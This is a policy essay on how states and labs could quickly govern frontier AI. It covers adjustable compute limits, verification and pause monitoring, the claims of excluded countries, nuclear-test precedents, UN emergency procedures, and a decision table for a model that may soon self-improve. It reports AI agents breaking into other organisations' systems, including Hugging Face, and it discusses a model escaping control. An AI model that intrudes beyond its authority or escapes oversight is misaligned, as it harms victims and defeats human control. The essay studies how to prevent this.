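The Montreal Protocol's shortcut probably suits frontier AI best. States would ratify a framework once, containing the permanent duties and voting rules, and keep the technical limits in an annex that they can adjust without ratifying again. Several proposals include limits based on computing power. The one announced in *new ai safety treaty paper out* would require rigorous oversight and audits above a threshold.

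Such a limit goes out of date because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the computation needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If r is that factor and the parties need d days to put a new limit into force, the old limit becomes too generous in the meantime by

r^(d/365)

If the limit took 236 days to become binding, as the 2007 Montreal adjustment did, it would be 2 times too high for r = 3 and about 14 times too high for r = 60. If it took 567 days, as the IMO's security code did, it would be between 5.5 and nearly 600 times too high. The range is wide because nobody measures algorithmic progress well, but even the lower end is a problem for a slow procedure.

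The parties could avoid the delay by writing a schedule for lowering the limit into the treaty. The limit might fall by a factor of three every year unless the parties voted to stop it. The Montreal schedules similarly fix cuts years ahead. Governments would then need a fast vote only for surprises, and the MIRI draft's 30-day orders could cover those.

An AI treaty could also copy Montreal's two majorities by requiring one among states that host frontier developers and another among states that don't. If the first group contained only the United States and China, its majority would require both, so each would keep its veto. The second group would also have a veto, which MIRI's draft doesn't give it, though no small country would have one alone. The hosts would probably complain that states with no laboratories could keep an outdated limit in place. An automatic schedule reduces that problem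 because the limit would keep changing even if the groups disagreed.

Adjustments can't deal with every change in the technology. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train a frontier model, but Barnett points out that a small cluster can run it afterwards. If a dangerous model already existed, the parties would have to control who runs it, and a treaty about training wouldn't let them do that unless it included that power from the start. They also couldn't verify that a state had deleted every copy, so an agreement that becomes binding three months after a release may come too late to control much. Barnett works at MIRI and shares its view of the danger, but the point applies to anyone who wants to keep the option of a limit.

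### What inspectors could check today

A government can accept a duty in an afternoon, but other states have to believe that it will comply. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) rates several kinds of agreement by whether states could check compliance now and after five years of serious work. States can already verify that they are pooling resources for a common goal and, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse, that they are sharing chips or knowledge of AI risks. They can't yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after five years. A joint system for detecting emergencies is rated "no" today and "maybe" after five years. Rules on AI weapons are rated "very limited" and "limited", so verification is another obstacle for the Geneva talks, besides Russia.

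Harack and colleagues assume that the technical and political conditions will be difficult, so their ratings may be too pessimistic. Other work on verification is not much more optimistic. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check limits on research, from whistleblowers to reviews of training code, and says that some are not ready for use. In its *Summary* (2026) of verification methods, MIRI expects basic tools soon but warns that existing chips may not be secure against a well-funded government.

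The negotiators of the 1963 test ban solved the same problem of verification by banning only the tests they could detect. An AI agreement made within weeks would have to start similarly, with duties to warn other governments of serious incidents and share the results of safety tests. States could add limits on training later, through the framework's adjustment procedure, as inspectors learned to check them. Even the duty to warn would be easier to evade than it was after Chernobyl, because a stolen model doesn't release fallout that other countries can detect, as Sweden did in 1986. Victims sometimes notice an intrusion, but they may not know which company's model caused it.

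Signing first and working out verification later is also risky. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that agree to pause frontier development. Each is tempted to advance in secret, and the other has to notice in time to respond. The pause holds only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than each country gains from the deal. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so each month a cheater could reach the frontier faster and the other country would need more intensive monitoring to catch it in time.

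In Gan's main example, the weaker country starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a halted leader. This catch-up time falls below 6.9 months in month 19 of the pause, when the agreement stops being worth its cost, and reaches 5.7 months after two years. If monitoring costs half as much, the pause can last almost 32 months, but if it costs twice as much, no agreement is possible even at the start.

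Gan offers the dates as an illustration, and they rest on assumptions, including that computing power doubles every six months. The model also leaves out the military secrets that inspectors might learn, which would make monitoring more burdensome. The mechanism is still plausible, and it suggests that a pause should also restrict new chips, because adding chips shortens the warning time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a US–Chinese pause from 2035 to 2040. On Gan's figures, less burdensome monitoring alone would support a pause for only about half of that period.

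## Answering the claims of countries and people left out

Every shortcut to a binding agreement leaves somebody out, usually the same countries. A population is excluded if a decision affects it and it had no part in making that decision, either directly or through its government. A decider who can't give an excluded population a vote may still owe it something.

### How many countries are missing

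In September 2024 an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General compared seven AI initiatives created outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the declaration from Britain's 2023 safety summit. Only the G7 members had joined all seven, and 118 of the UN's 193 members had joined none. Chesterman (2026), who was the advisory body's principal researcher, cites a rounded version of this count in *Architecture Without an Architect* as evidence that the most important AI documents have "hardly been 'global'". The count leaves out UN texts such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which nearly every state adopted, so it does not show that the 118 countries were missing from all international discussion of AI.

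Participation has since widened, but mostly in forums with little power. About 60 countries, including India and China, signed a statement at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and that August the UN General Assembly created a global dialogue on AI and a scientific panel. The newer groups remain small. By mid-November 2026, 164 UN members had not signed any of the Finnish–Norwegian, Paris and Pax Silica texts.

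Computing power is even more concentrated. In 2025 the Oxford researchers Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu found that the big cloud companies offered specialised AI chips in data centres in only about 30 countries. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that year that the United States had about 75% of the capacity of the large AI clusters it could identify and China about 15%, though its list covered at most a fifth of the world total. India and the Gulf states have since announced large data centres, many of which depend on American chips. A government without such machines cannot check a frontier model for itself, even if it has signed declarations on AI.

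### Who spoke at the Security Council

Four guests addressed the Security Council's meeting on frontier AI on 23 September: three heads of AI companies (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face) and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel. The former G20 sherpa who wrote in IPS Journal complained that, apart from the member states' representatives, the speakers included no women and nobody from civil society or the Global South. The Council could have invited the panel's other co-chair, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa.

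That is a fair complaint about the guests, but the Democratic Republic of the Congo has a seat on the Council. Its foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, used it to say that developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users" of technology designed elsewhere, or to receiving standards they had little part in shaping, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026).

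France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the meeting, writes in Le Grand Continent's *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026) that he summoned the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic because their models had broken into other people's systems over the summer. It makes sense to question the companies responsible, but the Council heard only one victim, Delangue, whose company had been attacked by OpenAI's agents. Australia is not a member of the Council, and France held the meeting as a briefing, a format in which non-members don't speak. Australia's prime minister therefore told reporters in New York, rather than the Council, about the break-in at his government's website.

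Altman told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and that governments accountable to their people must shape them (The Indian Express). He had released Astra twenty days earlier without any such process.

### What governments asked for in September

Every member may speak in the General Assembly's annual debate. The Center on International Cooperation counted 128 of 194 statements that mentioned AI, up from five statements four years earlier. The presidents or prime ministers of China, India and South Africa did not attend (Cyprus Mail's *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026)), though ministers spoke for India and South Africa. Women gave about 14% of the speeches, according to Anews' *60% of leaders mention AI at UN General Assembly speech* (2026).

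Most of the statements collected in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) asked for more than safety. Mia Mottley, prime minister of Barbados, wanted "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Ronald Lamola, South Africa's foreign minister, said "Africa must have a stake" in writing the rules and pointed to the continent's minerals. Congo's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, also mentioned minerals, including cobalt, and said the digital divide "cannot become an intelligence divide". Bangladesh asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access.

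These governments don't agree on what to do about the danger. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI. Javier Milei of Argentina promised "to not regulate preemptively". Delivering his president's speech, Nigerian vice-president Kashim Shettima said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, took the calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned the Security Council that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Pakistan also backs a Chinese-led initiative for cooperation on AI (Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026)).

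Brazil and India differ over who should make the rules. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that President Lula accused technology companies of bypassing the UN and its panel in "a race with no ethical boundaries". India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" with its own models. India can take this position because it has the engineers and the market to build them, which Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, lacks.

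Governments in the Global South do not share a single view on a pause. Withholding a model would please some of them and look like gatekeeping to others.

### Four different claims

| Claim | Who made it in September | What it rests on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A say in the decision | Barbados, South Africa | Being affected, and the equal standing of states or people | How large a say |
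| Protection from harm | Belize, which feared for "critical systems" | The duty not to harm others | How much risk counts as harm |
| A share of the benefits | Bangladesh, Congo | Need, or a contribution such as minerals | Who has to provide it |
| Freedom from rules written by others | India, Argentina | Self-government and state consent | What to do about danger that crosses borders |

The claim to protection has the widest support, since even statists like Nagel accept a duty not to harm outsiders. A government could meet this claim without giving foreigners any vote. The claim to a say in decisions needs a stronger premise, such as the all-affected principle, and a company could violate that claim without harming anyone.

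The claim to benefits rests on two arguments that favour different countries. Congo, which mines most of the world's cobalt, should get far more than Malawi if countries earn their share by contributing, but Malawi has at least as good a claim if shares depend on need. The need argument seems stronger, because having mineral deposits is mostly luck. The amounts at stake are real but not enormous. The International Monetary Fund estimates that AI could add about 4% to Sub-Saharan Africa's economy over a decade in good conditions, according to The Straits Times.

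The claims can also conflict. A long pause might protect Belize's hospitals and delay Nigeria's gains. If every state had a say in a world regulator, the majority could write rules that bind India against its will. A country's claim to be free from other people's rules is especially weak when its companies endanger others. Argentina can decline to regulate its own economy, but it has no right to let a developer there attack Uruguay. The claim is a better answer to an order like Lutnick's.

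### Benvenisti's argument that states are trustees

The international lawyer Eyal Benvenisti offers the most developed legal argument that governments must listen to foreigners. In a 2013 article, *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, he says that international law developed when states were like large houses on their own grounds. He compares states today to flats in a crowded tower block, where what one owner does affects the neighbours.

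He gives several reasons why sovereignty should carry duties to those neighbours. People govern their lives partly through their state, and foreign decisions can take that control away. All people have equal moral worth, so a system that divides them among states has to be justifiable to everyone. Each state also excludes the rest of humanity from part of the earth's resources, and the people it excludes may ask how it uses its share.

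His conclusion is more modest than these reasons suggest. A government may still put its own citizens first, but it must consider how its choices affect foreigners, let them be heard and explain its decisions. It should also accommodate foreigners when this does not disadvantage its own citizens. Under this standard, Lutnick would have had to hear from British hospitals before cutting them off in June, and to spare them if that added no danger for Americans.

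The duty applies to the US government, not directly to OpenAI, so a foreign patient worried about Astra would have to ask the US government to regulate the company. Officials can also easily pretend to comply by listening politely and changing nothing. But a hearing forces them to collect facts they might otherwise ignore, and it gives reviewers something to compare with the decision.

Trade judges have enforced a duty of this kind. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body ruled against an American ban on shrimp caught in ways that killed sea turtles. It accepted that saving turtles was a legitimate aim, but found that the United States had negotiated seriously with some countries and not with others, and that American officials had given exporting countries no formal chance to be heard and no written reasons for their decisions. The United States kept the ban but changed its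 procedure and opened talks, and in 2001 the same body rejected a challenge from Malaysia.

### The Marshall Islanders' petition of 1954

The United States was once literally a trustee of the Marshall Islands. From 1947 it governed them under an agreement with the UN that obliged it to protect the inhabitants' health and land, but it also tested nuclear weapons there.

On 1 March 1954, fallout from the Castle Bravo bomb landed on Rongelap Atoll. The Americans evacuated the islanders about two days later. The US Atomic Energy Commission announced that there were no burns and that everyone was reported well, although many islanders developed burns and lost hair.

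On 20 April about a hundred Marshallese sent a petition to the UN. They asked for the tests to stop immediately. If the tests were judged absolutely necessary for the good of everyone in the world, they asked for other things:

- precautions before each explosion, including moving people and their valuables to a safe distance
- instruction in safety, since the people of Rongelap would have avoided much danger if they had known not to drink the water
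- money for people who had to leave their homes

The petitioners explained that land was "the very life of the people", more than a place to plant crops or bury the dead. They had no power over the decision, and they drafted the petition carefully, asking for a say and then setting out the protection they would need if they didn't get one.

The United States exploded three more bombs before the UN's Trusteeship Council, which supervised such territories, took up the petition in July. The Council expressed regret and recommended that if the United States thought more tests necessary for world peace, it should take precautions, including those the petitioners had requested. It turned down Indian and Soviet proposals that went further. The United States then carried out 50 more tests in the islands, the last in 1958. People returned to Rongelap in 1957, and left again in 1985 because they feared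 the contamination. A tribunal later awarded islanders more than $2 billion in compensation, but most of it remains unpaid because the fund began with only $150 million.

The Marshallese had advantages that a British or Kenyan hospital lacks today: a trustee with written duties, an international body that accepted petitions from ordinary inhabitants, and visible injuries. They still could not stop the nuclear tests, partly because the trustee and its allies sat on the Trusteeship Council, which judged the trustee's conduct. That route is now closed in practice because the Council suspended its work in 1994, after the last trust territory became independent.

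### Australia and New Zealand against France

France began testing nuclear weapons in the air over French Polynesia in 1966, and wind carried some of the fallout to other countries. Australia and New Zealand protested for years. On 9 May 1973 they sued at the International Court of Justice, asking the court to order France to stop.

France denied that the court had jurisdiction and refused to appear. On 22 June, 44 days after the applications, the court voted eight to six to order France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on the two countries while the case was pending. France tested anyway that summer. New Zealand sent a frigate to the test zone with a cabinet minister aboard to draw the world's attention.

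France tested in the air again in 1974, but its new president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, and his ministers announced that France would stop atmospheric tests and continue underground. In December the court decided, by nine votes to six, that it no longer had anything to rule on. It reasoned that a state that publicly promises something, intending to be bound, is legally bound even if nobody negotiated for the promise or accepted it. Four of the dissenting judges objected that Australia had also wanted a ruling on whether the tests were lawful. When France resumed underground tests in 1995, New Zealand went back to the court and lost, because the 1974 case had concerned only tests in the air.

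It is hard to say how much the lawsuits achieved. Protests and trade boycotts were also putting pressure on France, and it could already test underground instead. But the two governments got a hearing within weeks, and France ended up legally bound to stop testing in the atmosphere.

A government's public promise is useful for AI because it takes effect on the day the government makes it. An American president could publicly promise to give foreign hospitals 30 days' notice before cutting off a model, and the promise would bind the United States in international law if the wording showed that intention. Enforcing it would be harder. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s and China has none in force, so another country could sue either of them there only if the country being sued agreed or a treaty provided for it.

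The UN General Assembly can ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion without the consent of the state concerned. Vanuatu, a Pacific country of roughly 300,000 people, led the campaign for one on climate change. The Assembly asked in March 2023, and in July 2025 the court answered that states have a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate system. An opinion on dangerous AI models could define states' duty not to harm outsiders before the next emergency, but it wouldn't be binding, and the climate opinion took 28 months.

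### The channels open now

The General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The members come from every region but serve as individuals and do not represent their governments. The panel may not prescribe policy, and its mandate excludes military AI. It published a preliminary report in July and a brief on runaway AI agents just before the September debate. Its clearest effect so far is Bengio's place at the Security Council. The panel cannot make a company hand over a model or delay a release.

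The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6–7 July, includes all governments along with companies, academics and civil society. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced four measures there: a Global Fund for AI, a network to build poorer countries' skills, a pledge on child safety and an initiative on the environment. These measures mostly answer the claim to a share of AI's benefits. Chesterman recalls that the UN's 2024 summit had no appetite for anything ambitious and very little money, so the fund could easily stay small.

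The Dialogue's two-day sessions are also too rare for fast decisions. Lutnick's order had ended six days before the first session opened. OpenAI released Astra in September, and the next session doesn't start until 3 May 2027, 300 days after the first one closed. The Dialogue's co-chairs write a non-binding summary.

Even a government with a seat may lack the staff to use it. At a 2025 Council debate, Algeria's foreign minister said that only 10 of the African Union's 55 members had adopted the regulations that AI requires (WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword*).

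These bodies represent states or experts. The political theorist Hélène Landemore would ask people directly. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposes three stages:

1. AI companies use their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people and produce a draft statement of principles within months.
2. People debate the draft with each other online, with AI facilitators.
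3. Citizens' assemblies, and referendums where possible, feed into a global assembly that can approve or replace the draft.

Landemore concedes that the first stage would have limited legitimacy, since users aren't a representative sample of humanity and the models that summarise their answers aren't value-neutral. About 2.2 billion people were not using the internet in 2025, most of them in countries that already lack a say. She replies that many constitutions people now accept excluded women at first and were corrected later. But the people who corrected them had the power to change the text, whereas companies would own this process unless the UN or governments took it over.

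The companies' own record is poor evidence that consultation changes decisions. Meta ran online discussions with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries in 2022, and OpenAI funded ten experiments in public input in 2023. In 2025, Anthropic showed that asking can be fast by using an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. But it asked what people used AI for and what they hoped from it, not whether Anthropic should release a particular model.

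### A government's claim and its people's claim

The two Pacific cases show that the government that complains is not always the one whose people are most at risk. French Polynesians lived closest to the French tests, but France represented them abroad, so no state sued for them. Australia had let Britain test nuclear bombs on its own territory in the 1950s, and fallout reached Aboriginal people whom nobody had asked. The Marshallese petition avoided this problem because the islanders wrote it themselves. Neither of the UN's new AI bodies has a procedure for petitions.

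The gap is widest where people can't remove their government. Pakistan told the Security Council in November that all states and segments of society should take part in developing new technologies, according to Anews' *Nuclear weapons must remain under human control* (2026). That is a good standard, and outsiders can fairly ask any government that repeats it whether its journalists and unions may criticise its AI policy.

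Some of an undemocratic government's claims are more suspect than others. A warning that a model can break into hospital records helps patients whoever governs them, especially if the hospitals receive it directly. A seat on a council mainly strengthens the ruler. Access to a powerful model might go to a clinic or to the secret police, so a supplier has good reason to favour the clinic. A ruler's claim to be free of rules made by others is weakest when his own people had no say in the rules he imposes on them.

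Even so, a dictator's lack of a mandate doesn't give one to anyone else. Lutnick doesn't speak for a country's patients just because their government doesn't. A decision-maker who distrusts a foreign government has to look for other evidence of what its people need, from doctors, local charities, exiles or surveys.

The same caution applies, less strongly, to democracies. Congo's government may use cobalt to bargain for data centres that do nothing for the people who mine it. President John Mahama of Ghana wants permanent African seats on the Security Council, with full veto powers, because 18% of the world's people live in Africa (MyJoyOnline's *No Nation is Inferior* (2026)). That share is a good argument for representing Africans better, but a veto would belong to whichever government held the seat.

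### Counting the claims when nobody can vote

Weighted votes and reserved seats only help in a body that already exists. Whoever has to decide without one shouldn't add the four claims into a single score, because a gain in one doesn't make up for a loss in another. For example, cheaper access to a chatbot next year doesn't compensate for a hospital losing its records now.

Protection should limit the decider's options. If one choice exposes outsiders to grave harm and another workable choice doesn't, the decider should rule out the first, and in either case should warn the people in danger. The Marshallese asked for this in 1954. Warning people is also quick. Altman himself urged the Security Council to set up secure channels for sharing new vulnerabilities with governments and operators of critical infrastructure (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on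 frontier AI* (2026)).

Withholding a model can harm outsiders too. Delangue told the Council that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face defended itself partly with a Chinese model, because comparable American tools had more restrictions. So decision-makers can't assume that withholding a model is the safe option for foreigners. A few calls to security teams abroad would take only hours and produce better evidence than guessing.

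The claim to be free of other people's rules should limit the decision's scope and duration, as the plea of necessity already does. The decider can usually wait a few weeks to meet the claim to benefits, provided it doesn't use the delay to give the benefits to its own side. The June exemption for American operators of critical infrastructure violated this condition.

The remaining claim, to a say in the decision, suffers most from haste. An official with one evening can't consult 193 governments but can read what they have already said in public. In the September speeches, Nigeria and Pakistan disagree about whether to slow down, but many countries object to a few countries or companies controlling access. A temporary restriction that applies equally to American and foreign hospitals, with published conditions for lifting it, would meet that objection better than an open-ended ban on foreigners.

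Inferring people's views from their speeches is a weak substitute for asking them, because officials will tend to find what suits them. Officials can make the process more honest by writing down, before they decide, the strongest objection they expect from abroad, who would make it and why they are overriding it. Outsiders could then dispute specific statements in that record. Outsiders also regain their claim to a say as soon as there is time to hear them, so the decider should have to hear them before extending the measure.

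## Matching the procedure to the time available

A decision-maker with more time can hear from more people before acting. Few international agreements become binding within weeks, but international bodies can meet, debate and vote much faster than they can make law.

### Emergency meetings at the UN and the WHO

The UN General Assembly can hold an emergency special session within 24 hours of a request. It gave itself this power in 1950, for cases where a veto stops the Security Council from dealing with a threat to peace. Any nine Council members or a majority of UN members can request a session, and no permanent member can veto the request.

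Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 and vetoed a UN Security Council resolution on the invasion the next day. On 27 February the Council called an emergency session of the General Assembly, which opened a day later. On 2 March, six days after the invasion, the Assembly voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw. The Assembly can only recommend, and Russia ignored the demand. The first such session, during the Suez crisis of 1956, called for a ceasefire four days after Israel attacked Egypt, and UN peacekeepers began arriving within two weeks of that call. American financial pressure on Britain probably did more than the vote to end the fighting.

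An AI emergency would be harder to put before either body, because someone would have to argue that a training run threatens peace. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* points out that the Security Council has no structured access to technical expertise on AI. The Council also has not worked out how AI bears on Article 39 of the UN Charter, under which it decides whether a threat to peace exists. Its ambassadors could meet within a day but have nobody to tell them what a laboratory had found.

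The director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare an emergency without a vote of governments, after hearing a committee of experts. The affected country can put its case to the committee. WHO's office in China learned of the Wuhan pneumonia cases on 31 December 2019. The committee was divided when it met on 22 and 23 January, and the director-general declared an emergency on 30 January, 30 days after the office learned of the cases. In the West African Ebola outbreak of 2014, the declaration took more than four months.

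States don't have to follow WHO's advice when it declares an emergency. In January 2020 it advised against travel restrictions, and many governments imposed them anyway. But two of WHO's rules would suit AI. A state must report a possible emergency within 24 hours of assessing it, and WHO's emergency recommendations lapse after three months unless the director-general renews them.

### The Emergency Platform

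In 2021 UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an Emergency Platform to bring governments together in other kinds of emergency. The United Nations' *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023) describes it as a set of protocols that the UN could activate when a disaster spread across many countries and sectors. The platform would have had no permanent staff or building. Governments would have kept the power to decide, and companies and charities able to help would have joined the talks, China Daily reported. The Stimson Center's *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform* describes the platform as convening automatically.

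Critics thought the proposed UN emergency protocols would give the Secretary-General too much power. The German journalist Norbert Häring, in *UN Secretary-General is asking for authority to call a global emergency*, quotes a draft of the UN's 2024 Pact for the Future that asked Guterres to write the protocols "for the consideration of Member States". His headline therefore seems exaggerated, because governments would have seen the protocols before anyone used them. Critics could still reasonably ask who would decide that a shock was serious enough to use them.

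The final pact left the platform out and asked Guterres only to consider ways of strengthening the UN's response. The UN's progress page, *Action 54(a)*, lists an internal task team and a short paper, both finished by mid-2025. In December 2025, more than four years after the original proposal, the consultation with governments was still to come. Governments that would not approve a procedure for meeting will probably be even slower to approve one for stopping a training run.

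### Meetings that a capability threshold triggers

The Finnish–Norwegian call of September 2026 revives part of this idea. The text published by the President of the Republic of Finland calls on UN members to explore an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Guterres endorsed the suggestion the same day, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The call doesn't specify who would set or measure the thresholds, or how soon states would have to meet.

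Its sponsors are also flexible about the venue. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, prefers a UN body but doesn't want anyone to reject the idea because of the UN label, while Støre hopes the G7 and G20 will take it up (DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, a Romanian report). Chinese experts may prefer the UN, since the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), to which researchers from Alibaba, Tencent and the Chinese Academy of Sciences contributed, proposes a framework centred on it. Krasodomski's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to secure guardrails only if the United States and China join. A threshold meeting would need them even more, since most of the laboratories that could cross a threshold are American or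 Chinese.

Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compares the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency opened in 1957, more than three years after President Eisenhower proposed it. A rule for calling meetings could take effect sooner because it needs only a list of telephone numbers, a chair and an agreed trigger.

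Two international groups endorsed by the UN have already agreed to act when the chance of a sizeable asteroid hitting the earth passes 1%. Asteroid 2024 YR4 passed that threshold in January 2025. One group notified governments within days, and the other, which plans space missions, discussed the asteroid in Vienna the following week. The estimate peaked at about 3% in February and then fell almost to zero. The false alarm did little damage because passing the threshold led only to a warning and a meeting. An AI threshold could likewise be low if it triggered only a meeting, but one that automatically halted a training run would have to be much higher.

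Any observatory can check an asteroid's path, but the company that owns an AI model usually runs the tests on it and may lose money if the result is bad. Nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds for extra caution but have no common benchmark, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), which also recommends preparing crisis protocols before they are needed.

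The definition of the threshold also determines how much time is left. One of OpenAI's 2025 definitions of critical self-improvement required a model to speed up progress fivefold for several months. A meeting triggered by that definition would start months late. A useful trigger has to use earlier signs, such as how much of the research the model can already do alone. In October the British government said it was considering a law that would make companies report serious AI incidents, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). Such a law would need to cover warning signs too, because a model about to cross a threshold hasn't yet caused an incident.

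### Chatham House's argument that only a crisis will work

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt that governments will agree on much of this in ordinary times. The United States has no incentive to bind its own industry by treaty, and China can't accept outside inspection of its model weights. They argue that rapid cooperation may become possible only when a crisis makes inaction unacceptable, and that the opportunity will pass as attention moves on.

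They therefore want governments to keep a treaty ready. Its core duties would be fixed, other parts would vary with the kind of crisis, and existing bodies would enforce it. An American-led draft of the Montreal Protocol's 2016 amendment existed for years before governments adopted it.

Wilkinson and colleagues think a crisis is most likely to lead to cooperation when it harms all major powers equally, its cause is clear, people trust the experts and a suitable institution already exists. The 2008 financial crash met these conditions, but COVID-19 met few of them. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 was a mixed case. Malicious software infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost the British health service £92 million. A security researcher stopped it that evening by buying a web domain. Technicians in several organisations cooperated well, but no international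 body was responsible for responding, so few international rules followed.

The events of 2026 only partly fit the theory. Within four months of the attack on Hugging Face, governments had produced an appeal, a US–China dialogue and the Paris Declaration, none of them binding. Wilkinson and colleagues could reply that the shock was too small, but no evidence could refute the theory if every shock that fails to produce a treaty counts as too small.

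This theory is also dangerous to rely on when the first serious accident could be too severe to recover from. When a laboratory warns that a model is about to improve itself, no one has been harmed yet, and the laboratory's own government may see a chance to get ahead of its rivals. Judged by Wilkinson and colleagues' own conditions, governments would probably do little. This is the best reason for their further proposal that emergency powers should start automatically under conditions set beforehand, include temporary limits on operations, and remain subject to the courts.

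### Acts that can and cannot be undone

An act is reversible if the decider can later restore roughly the position people were in before. Pausing a training run comes close. Engineers save copies of a model as it trains, so they can restart from the latest copy, having lost time and perhaps their lead over rivals. Publishing a model's weights is the clearest irreversible act. Some other cases are less obvious:

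- Letting the run continue looks like doing nothing, but it may be irreversible if the model learns to improve itself and escapes control.
- Deleting the model destroys the evidence that reviewers would need.
- Giving the weights to an allied government is hard to undo, since nobody can prove that it kept no copy.
- Explaining in public how the model improves itself would help other laboratories do the same. The laboratory should therefore announce the danger but give the method only to people who need to check it.

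Even a pause becomes harder to reverse as it goes on. After a month a company has lost money, but after two years its team may have left.

Allowing only reversible acts in a short window lets a decider correct its mistakes, which are more likely when it has heard few people and seen little evidence. A pause can also give it more time. If the danger comes from one run, stopping that run can turn a three-day window into a thirty-day one. Most importantly, the rule removes a reason to exaggerate the urgency. A company that wants to publish a model's weights would gain nothing by announcing the choice three days before a deadline, because publication can't be undone and the rule would make the company wait.

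The rule needs an exception for warnings. Telling a hospital about a flaw in its software can't be undone, and the warning may leak to criminals, but the hospital needs it to protect itself. The rule also works badly when a rival is equally close to the same result, since stopping one run doesn't stop the other. That is a good reason to seek a matching pause from the rival, but not to give up on pausing.

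### A laboratory's model may soon improve itself

Suppose a laboratory in California reports that a model now in training may soon improve itself without human help. The window is the time left before the laboratory expects to lose the ability to stop. The limits in the table are a standard for judging what each decider does, and no law cited so far would impose them.

| Window and decider | Notified | Heard | Voting | Permissible acts | When they lapse |
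|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days, firm | Its government, testing institutes, other laboratories | Its own dissenters, one outside tester | Its board | Pause the run, isolate the model | No end date needed for its own pause |
| 3 days, state | Other governments, the UN | The firm, its testing institute, embassies in writing | Cabinet | Order a pause, preserve the evidence | After 30 days |
| 3 days, coalition | Non-members | The firm, the host state, a few exposed countries | Members, if voting rules exist | Ask all hosts for matching pauses | After 30 days |
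| 30 days, firm | The public | Several testers, foreign governments, users | Outside testers, if given a veto | Keep the pause, test in isolation | Each test permit ends with the test |
| 30 days, state | All governments | Foreign hospitals and governments, rival firms | Legislature | Pause all comparable runs | After 6 months |
| 30 days, coalition | All UN members | Non-members, in open session | Members and a group of exposed non-members | Joint pause with checks | After 6 months |
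| 6 months, firm | The public | Anyone who responds to its plan | Whoever licenses the run | Apply to restart | The application covers one version |
| 6 months, state | All governments | Citizens at home, foreign governments | Legislature | Set lasting rules at home, license a restart if the coalition agrees | Licence after 90 days if unused |
| 6 months, coalition | All UN members | Governments, experts, a citizens' assembly | All willing states, by two majorities | Allow or refuse a restart, agree on limits | Limits at a fixed review, permission after 90 days if unused |

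With three days left, the firm should pause first and make its calls afterwards. The pause mainly binds the firm, so it needs no expiry date, but restarting past the danger point would expose everyone else and need outside agreement. A government order to pause would be much easier to justify than the order of 12 June, because nobody yet depends on a model that is still in training.

Telling China about the run might be dangerous, because the news could provoke a pre-emptive attack. Keeping it secret is also risky, since spies may discover the run but not the pause. Washington could reduce the danger by disclosing the run and the pause together and offering proof that the run had stopped. Until the US–China incident channel works, this disclosure would depend on officials who know each other.

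A coalition can get other host governments to match the pause, but it can't switch off a data centre in California. It would need voting rules written beforehand, because ministers can't negotiate them in three days. Without those rules, its members could only discuss the pause on a call, though that might still be enough if the United States and China both joined.

Thirty days is long enough that decision-makers should also hear from outsiders. The UN General Assembly took six days to reach its vote on Ukraine, and WHO's experts met twice in the month before the COVID-19 declaration. The testing could follow Ord and colleagues' advice for particle colliders, with one hostile team and one neutral one. A company could also give those testers a contractual veto over the restart, so that outsiders could block it without a new law.

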